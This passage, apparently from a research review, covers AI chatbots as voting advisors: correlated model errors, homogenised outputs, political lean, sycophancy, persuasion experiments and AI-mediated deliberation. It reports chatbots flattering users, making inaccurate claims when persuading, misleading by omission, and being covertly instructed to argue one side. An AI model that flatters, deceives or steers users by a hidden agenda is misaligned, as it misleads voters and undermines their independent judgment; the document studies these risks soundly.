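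Estlund's example cannot be extended to a whole electorate. Each of his voters is right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right, but only 50% of the time when the leader is wrong. In a large electorate, the share of correct votes would therefore drop whenever the leader made a mistake. If the votes were independent, that share would be nearly the same every time. At most 96 voters can have these accuracy rates and still vote independently. In larger electorates, deference is safe only if few enough people defer, as the 9% limit shows.

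Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann (2012) also think that real voters violate independence, and they proved a more modest theorem. It allows for questions that most voters get wrong because their shared evidence is misleading. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but the reliability of even a very large electorate is limited by the reliability of its evidence.

Suppose the evidence favors the right answer on 80% of questions, where each voter is right 58% of the time, and the wrong answer on the other 20%, where each voter is right 42% of the time. Voters are still right about 55% of the time on average, but the majority of a large electorate is right on only 80% of questions instead of nearly all. If these voters all followed an advisor that is right 80% of the time, the election would be no less accurate, and a better advisor would make it more accurate. The drop from 99.9%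 to 80% is therefore a worst case, because it assumes that voters would otherwise make independent errors, which real voters do not.

Voters already follow parties and media, but these sources often disagree, so their influence partly cancels out. Suppose 20% of voters follow one newspaper, 20% follow another that always takes the opposite side, and the remaining 60% decide independently and choose the right option 55% of the time. The right option wins with 53% of the vote, 20% from one newspaper's readers and 33% from the independent voters. If both groups of readers switched to one chatbot, the right option would get only 33% whenever the chatbot was wrong. A shared chatbot is dangerous because voters of every party could rely on it, which rarely happens with a partisan newspaper.

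### Several advisors, and whether they make the same mistakes

Competing chatbots could restore some of this variety. Suppose voters divide equally among three advisors and copy their choices, and each advisor is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right when at least two advisors are, which happens about 90% of the time. With nine such advisors, it is right 98% of the time. But if one advisor has more than half the voters, it decides every result alone, much as a popular delegate can in liquid democracy. And if all nine are wrong together on one question in ten, the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time. Karge and colleagues note that in the worst case, where all the leaders err in the same direction, several leaders are equivalent to one.

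*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models often make the same mistakes. It compared models on two public collections of test results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time, but one pair from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong.

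Asking several models and taking the most common answer can fail because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not show which one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examined the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and found that even a large committee can be wrong because its members share errors.

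These tests used questions with agreed answers and did not cover political advice, where there is usually no agreed answer about which party to choose. The closest political evidence comes from the voter-matching tests. Four chatbots steered most of the Dutch profiles towards the same two parties, and the Danish team found that models from several companies over-recommended the same three parties. A voter who asks a second chatbot to check the first may therefore get the same mistake twice and take it for confirmation.

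### The argument that diverse groups decide better

Another argument for diversity is that it helps groups find good options. In 2004, the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published a theorem about groups that search for the best solution to a problem. Each member improves on a proposal in her own way until she gets stuck. The best individual problem-solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, while in a more varied group someone usually sees a further improvement. Under the theorem's conditions, a varied group drawn at random from a large pool outperforms a group of the best individuals.

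The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result to defend democracy, arguing that many diverse citizens will usually decide better than a few experts. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem is trivial and shows little about diversity. The theorem assumes that every solution short of the best can be improved by at least one member, so a large enough group is bound to succeed. But real citizens may all overlook the same solution. Voters also usually choose between candidates or proposals that others have put forward, so the theorem applies more naturally to debate before a vote than to the vote itself.

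*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) defines a more diverse group as one whose members are less likely to copy an opinion leader. It then calculates how much more competent voters would have to be to match a given gain in independence. In an electorate where voters are right 55% of the time and 5% copy the leader, reducing the share who copy by about 1.7 percentage points protects the majority from a wrong leader as much as making every voter right 56% of the time. The result supports independent judgment, but it doesn't show that varied backgrounds or opinions are valuable in themselves.

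Shared advice could weaken debate even if every voter made their own judgment. According to the encyclopedia, people who already reason alike and know the same things gain little from deliberating. If citizens on both sides of a rent control debate had asked the same chatbot for the main considerations, they might have few new ones to offer each other.

### Whether AI makes writing and opinions more alike

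How likely many voters are to get the same advice depends partly on how much chatbots' answers vary. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They sampled 50 answers per request from each model and used software to score how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning practically the same. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same Chinese family wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

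Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate how alike the ideas are. The original study used answers to unrelated requests as its reference point, and their similarity was only about 0.11. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score much higher than that even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety, so some convergence remains after the correction.

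Neither team knows whether people would give more varied answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them. They also found that asking for something unexpected reduced the share of answers built on the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Users can therefore get somewhat more varied answers by asking for them, but few voters looking for quick advice are likely to do so.

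Most of these requests were for creative writing or ideas, and the studies did not test political advice. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) does include a human comparison, but its task was also nonpolitical. It looked at what stands out to readers in a text, and the models agreed with each other several times more than with the readers.

*Technohybridism* (2026) summarises several experiments showing that AI help can make people's work more alike, at least in the short run. In one, writers who received ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories resembled one another more. In another, people who wrote with a chatbot-style model produced less varied content. In a third, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Most of this work covers single sessions, so it cannot show whether people go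 on writing alike when they stop using AI. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that using AI in science can also change the conclusions that scientists draw.

The evidence on political opinions is thinner. In one experiment in the *Technohybridism* summary, people who wrote with a model set to favour one side of a debate moved towards that side, both in their text and in the views they reported afterwards. If most writers used the same slanted model, such shifts would all go in one direction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models mathematically how bias in an AI that rewrites people's messages would affect the opinions a whole network settles on. In the simulations of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an AI told to be neutral pulled groups away from extreme views. The group members were also simulated, so the study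 is weak evidence about real citizens.

Users' preferences may work against uniform advice. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people interacted with AI assistants set to hold particular opinions. Participants preferred assistants that shared their views and found them more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. Companies that want to please their users therefore have a reason to give conservatives and socialists different answers. Such advisors would not push the whole electorate in one direction, but they would also be unlikely to correct mistaken voters.

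## How far AI advisors can steer the people who consult them

An AI advisor can take a voter's views as given and recommend the wrong party. It can also change her views, so that a different party suits her by the end of the conversation. This isn't necessarily harmful. A voter who opposes a carbon tax may change her mind for a good reason after asking a chatbot how the tax works and learning that she would get most of the money back as a rebate. Whether such influence is worrying depends on how the advisor changes her views and on who, if anyone, directs it.

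### Persuasion and manipulation

A speaker persuades by reasons when he offers considerations the listener can examine and reject. He manipulates her when he wins her agreement by deceiving her or bypassing her judgment, for example by frightening her about something unrelated to the question. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) treats this loss of autonomy as one of several worries about AI influence. Even an advisor that respects each user's reasoning could shift a whole electorate towards one party, or change beliefs in ways unrelated to the truth.

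The distinction is hard to apply to chatbots because a chatbot can mislead with arguments that are individually fair. If a voter asks about rent control, it might accurately describe four studies that found harm, all of which she can check, and leave out three that found none. David Rand says in Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A party canvasser selects facts too, but the voter knows which side he is on and allows for that. If she thinks the chatbot is neutral, she makes no such allowance and overestimates the chance that it shares her aims, which can leave her worse off than if she had decided alone. Advocacy therefore comes close to manipulation when its purpose is hidden.

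### Who could steer an advisor

A chatbot's developer has the most direct means of steering its users. Every major chatbot runs on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see and the company can change at any time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. Users noticed at once. A subtler instruction, such as one to favour some sources over others, would be harder to spot.

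Advertisers and campaigns could pay a developer for influence. Without the developer's cooperation, they could still publish web pages that chatbots are likely to retrieve, a practice called generative engine optimisation. ChatGPT repeated a mistake from one man's test website when *The Washington Post* asked it for a voter guide, so one site may be enough to influence an answer. Governments can put pressure on developers in their own countries. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, note that governments produce or influence many models, which raises fears that they will bias these models towards the ruling party.

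A model can also lean one way without anyone intending it. Aldahoul and colleagues gave American survey questions on policy to three families of models, each in two versions. One version had only learned to predict text, and the other had been trained further to act as a helpful assistant. Most of the text predictors were near the political centre. After the further training, all three families had moved left, close to the average answers of self-described strong Democrats. The preferences of the people who rated answers during that training may explain the shift, although the comparison doesn't show this.

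The lean is weaker in ordinary conversation. The same researchers gave five other models real political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. Three more language models then classified each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral. Between 64% and 81% of each model's answers were neutral. The share of liberal answers exceeded the share of conservative ones by 6 percentage points for the original ChatGPT answers and by 23.5 points for Mistral Large 3. These figures are approximate because the three classifying models often gave the same answer different labels.

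### Flattery

An advisor can also fail by telling users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Eder and colleagues found that people consider assistants that share their opinions more trustworthy and competent, which gives developers a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy. A sycophantic advisor makes voters surer of views they have not tested, even though it does not move them to another party.

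Suppose a voter has a 55% chance of having picked the better of two options and believes that her advisor is right 80% of the time. If the advisor judges independently, both are right with probability 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, and both are wrong with probability 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. If they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 0.44 / 0.53, or 83%. But if the advisor agrees with everyone, its agreement carries no information and her chance is still 55%. She feels that she has checked her choice and sees less reason to keep looking.

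### Chatbots that researchers told to persuade

The best-known evidence comes from two papers published in December 2025. In the first, in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments around three national elections. Two months before the 2024 American election, they randomly assigned 2,306 citizens to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which was instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

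On a 100-point scale of candidate preference, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Waldron reports that the larger figure is about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opponents' attitudes and voting intentions shifted by about 10 points. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became slightly more favourable, according to *Nature*'s press release. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

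Arguments about policy were more persuasive than arguments about personality, and the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those on the other side, even though they had been instructed to be factual. A campaign using such a chatbot could therefore spread false claims without meaning to.

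*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British participants discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

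Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the chatbots:

- **Size.** A model trained with ten times as much computation was about 1.6 points more persuasive.
- **Personal data.** Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point on average.
- **Instructions.** Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values did less, and some made the model less persuasive.
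- **Training for persuasion.** The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a user's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the best predicted result. This lifted a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o.

The last result matters for who could steer voters, because a small group could run such a model on modest equipment, outside any company's safeguards.

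More persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. The researchers rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate overall. When they told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting at its most persuasive would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product, since a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than one told to use real evidence. Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones.

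Later work mostly confirms that chatbots can outperform human campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In the first experiment, conversations with chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, against 13.5 for a campaign video. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, since the video lasted a minute or less and the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. The study also found that instructing GPT-4.1 to concentrate on information made it less persuasive, so this instruction does not make every model more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found, in four experiments with 6,923 people, that AI was more persuasive than highly paid expert persuaders who typed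 their arguments.

Changing someone's answer on a scale is easier than changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses or to give money to a cause. It found that conversations with AI could move them to act, though none of these experiments observed voting.

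### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

Most voters consult products that their developers have told to be neutral, or at least have not told to campaign. Aldahoul and colleagues also tested this case in a randomised experiment. Voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved on average 3.5 percentage points towards the position the model expressed in tests. All of that effect came from models instructed to argue one side, which moved people more than 10 points further than the others did. Models that conversed naturally had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest shift the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. A model's lean in questionnaires is therefore weak evidence that it changes its users' views.

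A chatbot with a hidden instruction to take a side can shift people's views, even when they are using it for research. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans use GPT-3.5, an older model, with secret instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Four in five began by asking what the topic was. In the other task, they played a mayor dividing money among four public services and asked the chatbot for feedback. In both tasks, participants with a biased chatbot moved towards its side, often against their own party. Democrats who had the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 points on average, and Republicans who had the liberal one cut public safety's by 6.6. *A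 Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that even a seemingly neutral chatbot can affect budget preferences by framing the choice in terms of a value such as fiscal conservatism.

In Fisher's experiment, participants who recognised the AI's bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who saw ChatGPT as politically biased resisted its attempts to correct their mistakes about economics. Timing may explain the difference. In the economics experiment, participants suspected bias before the conversation, so they could discount what they were about to read. Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only at the end of their experiment.

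### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues studied what a company could achieve by secretly changing a chatbot that people use for other things. They built their own, with web search, voice and a mobile version, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. To make switching easier, they asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot. For four weeks the participants used the new one for tasks such as planning trips, and they came to trust it slightly more.

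In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The second used one with secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Everyone was paid for having at least ten conversations a week.

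Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the covert chatbot a good chance of swaying people. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it can come up naturally when people talk about jobs or money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that studies it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

The covert chatbot still had few chances to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, across 92,308 conversations in the group, 60% of users had seen a mention.

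They measured attitudes with three questions and expressed the change in standard deviations, which means dividing it by the usual spread of answers in the group. The open conversation had roughly ten times the effect of the covert campaign:

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on the five-point answer scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
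| Change in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The one-point change in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

### Why one open conversation did more

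For the covert campaign to work, users had to see the argument and be moved by it. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who saw its side of the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who saw the argument because of their assignment. Universal exposure would thus have roughly doubled the effect but left it at about a fifth of 0.36, so most of the gap comes from the weakness of the message.

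The covert message was weak because it was brief and incidental. In a typical conversation where it came up, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that long, fact-filled exchanges persuade best. Repetition did not make up for the brevity. The third of users whose earlier habits gave the message the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more.

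Part of the difference comes from timing, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the covert effect days or weeks after most mentions. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the British experiment, it would fall to about 0.14 after a month, four times the covert effect instead of ten. The covert effect was 0.099 among users who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, though that comparison is less reliable because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group.

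The models could persuade people. In a separate survey experiment, the two models that powered the platform moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation. The same kind of covert instruction also worked when the researchers paid users to discuss a set topic. In the weeks before the main experiment, a chatbot instructed to be positive about social media moved users' opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

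Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue openly to persuade many people, which would be easier to regulate and might drive users away. Users of the covert chatbot did rate it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. However, they sent about as many messages as the others, so the evidence for a commercial penalty is what people said they would do. The experiment could have understated the effect, because the instructions were deliberately restrained, nobody trained the models for persuasion, and participants knew that they were in a study. But opinions about abortion or a presidential candidate are probably harder to change than opinions about basic income.

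### Voters who ask for advice

The finding is reassuring about chatbots that bring up politics when a user asks for something else, such as a recipe. But a voter who uploads her ballot has already brought up politics, so the chatbot no longer faces the main difficulty of covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues recognise that chatbots have the most opportunity to influence users in this situation, but they give two reasons not to be alarmed.

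Conversations with AI advisors about elections are rare. In an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September 2026, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But a voter may have many conversations and needs only one to get a recommendation. At those rates, people who each had 200 conversations during a campaign would have about one on elections on average, and roughly one person in fifty would ask how to vote, close to the 3% of adults in Pew's survey who wanted suggestions on how to choose.

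Their other reason is that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose opinions are the hardest to change. This may be true of people who argue about policy for pleasure, but it fits badly with the French election survey. In that survey, the young and the poor were the most likely to get help choosing how to vote, and most people who got help decided in the last few days before the election.

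Even a small group of advice-seekers can affect an election. If 7% of voters ask an AI advisor, as in Scotland, and a slanted answer changes the choice of 21% of them, one side gains about 1.5 points of the vote, which widens the margin in a two-party race by 3 points. The 21% figure is surely too high for a well-known candidate, since the effect was measured immediately and on an issue that few people had thought about. It could be too low for a seat on a county water board, about which most voters know nothing. The persuasion experiments have mostly used issues and candidates on which people already had views.

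People do not automatically follow advice they asked for. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 450 people decided how much of a £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with one of 150 other participants, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. This is the closest evidence on advice-seekers, but it is only partly comparable to voters' decisions. Most people have some idea of how generous they want to be, while a voter facing 61 candidates for governor may have no initial preference. Fisher's participants, who asked a secretly biased chatbot about topics they had barely heard of, were more like that voter, and their views did shift.

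Public dislike of automated campaigning does little to protect people who seek advice from AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. In both countries, people judged contact by an AI chatbot less acceptable than contact by a human campaigner, and a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also disliked outreach that openly aimed to persuade. Such reactions should limit the reach of a party's chatbot, but they do not arise when a voter starts the conversation herself with a product she uses every day and takes to be neutral.

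The risk to these voters therefore depends mainly on whether someone has instructed or trained their advisor to take a side. If nobody has, the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues suggests that its lean will change few opinions, although the advisor may still name the wrong party, as Gemini did for almost a third of German voters. If someone has, a bias that appears only in answers to direct political questions would be harder for users to notice than Grok's outbursts. Outside auditors could find it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and watching for changes.

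### Which influence is acceptable

Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench to help auditors judge whether a chatbot's influence on people's opinions is bad, without anyone having to agree on which opinions are correct. It compares that influence with the effect of a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as this process does, Hewitt and colleagues count that as initial evidence that its influence is acceptable.

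Researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects that included taxes, climate, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. They then ran an experiment with 4,088 Americans. Three quarters discussed some of the proposals with one of six leading AI models, which had no instructions to persuade, and the rest chatted about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in views with the change in the original poll. The two were positively related for both the political proposals and those about chatbots, but not in the travel group. The six models had much the same influence, though users liked some far more than others.

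Deliberation in the polls narrowed the spread of opinions, but people's views were slightly more spread out after they talked to a chatbot. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but did not shrink with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, since a chatbot is more likely than a fellow citizen who disagrees to tell people what they want to hear. They did not test this, and the rise in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group.

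The benchmark compares people's final opinions, so it cannot establish how they reached them. A chatbot would score well if it frightened or deceived people into the conclusions of a deliberative poll, and badly if it gave them better information than the poll's experts had and this led them elsewhere. Hewitt and colleagues accept both points and advise developers not to train models to match the benchmark. They add that experts have to choose the briefing material, which no one can do neutrally, and that polls go out of date, which is why they left out immigration.

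DeliberationBench is more useful for detecting change between versions of a model. If one version moved opinions as deliberation does and the next did not, that would be a good reason to look for a cause, especially on a subject where the developer stood to gain. The benchmark cannot yet detect such changes in voting advice, because deliberative polls of this kind ask about policies, and no comparable record exists of how informed discussion changes people's choice of candidate.

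## AI as a mediator of public debate and as a stand-in for citizens

James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative polls behind DeliberationBench, argues that democracies struggle to count everyone equally, include as many people as possible, and have citizens think an issue through, all at the same time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) argues that a mass vote achieves equality and inclusion without much thought, while a deliberative poll achieves equality and careful discussion for only a small group. AI might ease this conflict in two ways. In AI-mediated deliberation, citizens still take part, and an AI system summarises their views or drafts common statements so that a discussion can include many more of them. With an AI proxy, citizens don't take part, and the system debates or votes for them.

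### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The machine works like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes a text that everyone might accept, so participants never talk to one another.

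A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 statements, given the opinion that participant wrote.
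4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of the winning statement.
7. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way. The participants rank them, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

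The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements two at a time so that near-identical drafts don't split the vote. Suppose the machine has written three similar versions of a compromise that three of five participants favour, while the other two favour a rival statement. If everyone named a single favourite, each version could get one vote and the rival would win with two. In pairwise comparisons, every version beats the rival by three to two.

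When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, the simulated election mattered most for how strongly groups endorsed the result. In that election, a model votes on each participant's behalf before she has seen any of the drafts, which is a small act of delegation.

### Comparison with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through an online research platform. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of about six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. Mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that their group liked best. In every round, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also agreed with the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled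 for length (the machine's averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105). A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

The AI outperformed the human mediators only modestly, and none of them was a professional. They also received no critiques to respond to, so the comparison covers only first drafts. The AI's practical advantage is that it drafts a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

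The critiques improved the statements. Across three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might like a text more after putting work into it, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people. All of them wrote critiques, but the machine received the critiques for only some of the statements that participants then ranked. Participants ranked those statements higher than the others.

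### Did groups agree more afterwards?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share of a group from the larger camp's. If 80% of a group agrees that taxes are too high and 20% disagrees, the group scores 60. Groups scored about eight points higher on average after using the machine. Each person who changes sides shrinks one camp and enlarges the other, so about four people in every hundred joined the larger camp. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

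Participants might have changed their views only because they learned what others thought. To test this, the researchers had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions without any mediation, and these groups did not converge. Groups did converge in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's. The effect therefore seems to come from having a mediator, human or AI, draft a common text.

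The researchers also worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies, to run a virtual assembly of 200 people who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, all the groups discussed the same nine questions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
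|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strongest for prisons and asylum, and opinions on Brexit did not change. Groups whose statements leaned towards a position were not clearly more likely to adopt it, which counts against the idea that a biased AI steered them. However, the test had only 200 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

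### Agreement on a text and mutual understanding

Participants could endorse a statement without asking an opponent a question. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several critics who think this misses the point of deliberation. One of them, Volpe, notes that Habermas treated a measure of agreement as a precondition for proper discussion and did not hold that deliberation should aim at consensus. On this view, citizens need a conversation, and a system that searches for the most widely endorsed wording gives them a document instead. The *Communications of the ACM* blog post *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

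Tessler and several co-authors reply in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* that common ground can consist of claims people accept for the sake of a discussion without believing them deeply. A statement can also record where a group agrees and disagrees, which gives the next debate an agenda. In surveys after the experiments, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one.

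Those surveys recorded what people felt they had learned. In a stricter test, each participant would explain an opponent's reasons and the opponent would judge the explanation. There are also two possible explanations for why people converged after reading a blended statement but not after reading one another's opinions. The statement may have helped them see the merits of the other side, or they may have found a smoothly worded text easier to agree with than the people whose opinions it combined.

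AI can improve a conversation without drafting a common text. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to word each message, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let political opponents speak and argue in public. Neither changed their policy views. For neighbours who have to live with a decision, this kind of goodwill may matter more than an agreed text. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* accepts that a policy may fail in practice if the people who agreed to it do not trust one another.

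### Whether minority views disappear

Tessler and colleagues found that a system that looks for broad endorsement still gave weight to minority opinions. They used software to place each text on a scale from full agreement with a proposal to full disagreement, then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions needed to have for the group statement to end up where it did. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was 0.29. It rose to 0.36 after the critiques, probably because the minority objected to a first draft that pleased the majority, and the revision moved toward the minority's view.

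This is good evidence that the machine does not simply favor the majority. But the line measures only how far a text leans for or against a proposal, so it cannot show whether a statement leaves out someone's reasons. Suppose one participant opposes lowering the voting age to 16 because she fears that teachers will pressure their pupils, while another thinks teenagers know too little. A statement that mentions "concerns about readiness" could sit at the right point on the line and still omit the first participant's argument. The majority also grew somewhat more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%.

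The machine may also represent some people better than others. Language models can be less accurate about people who write non-standard English, and if the model in step 3 predicts a participant's preferences incorrectly, it casts the wrong vote for her. One remedy is to show participants their predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes.

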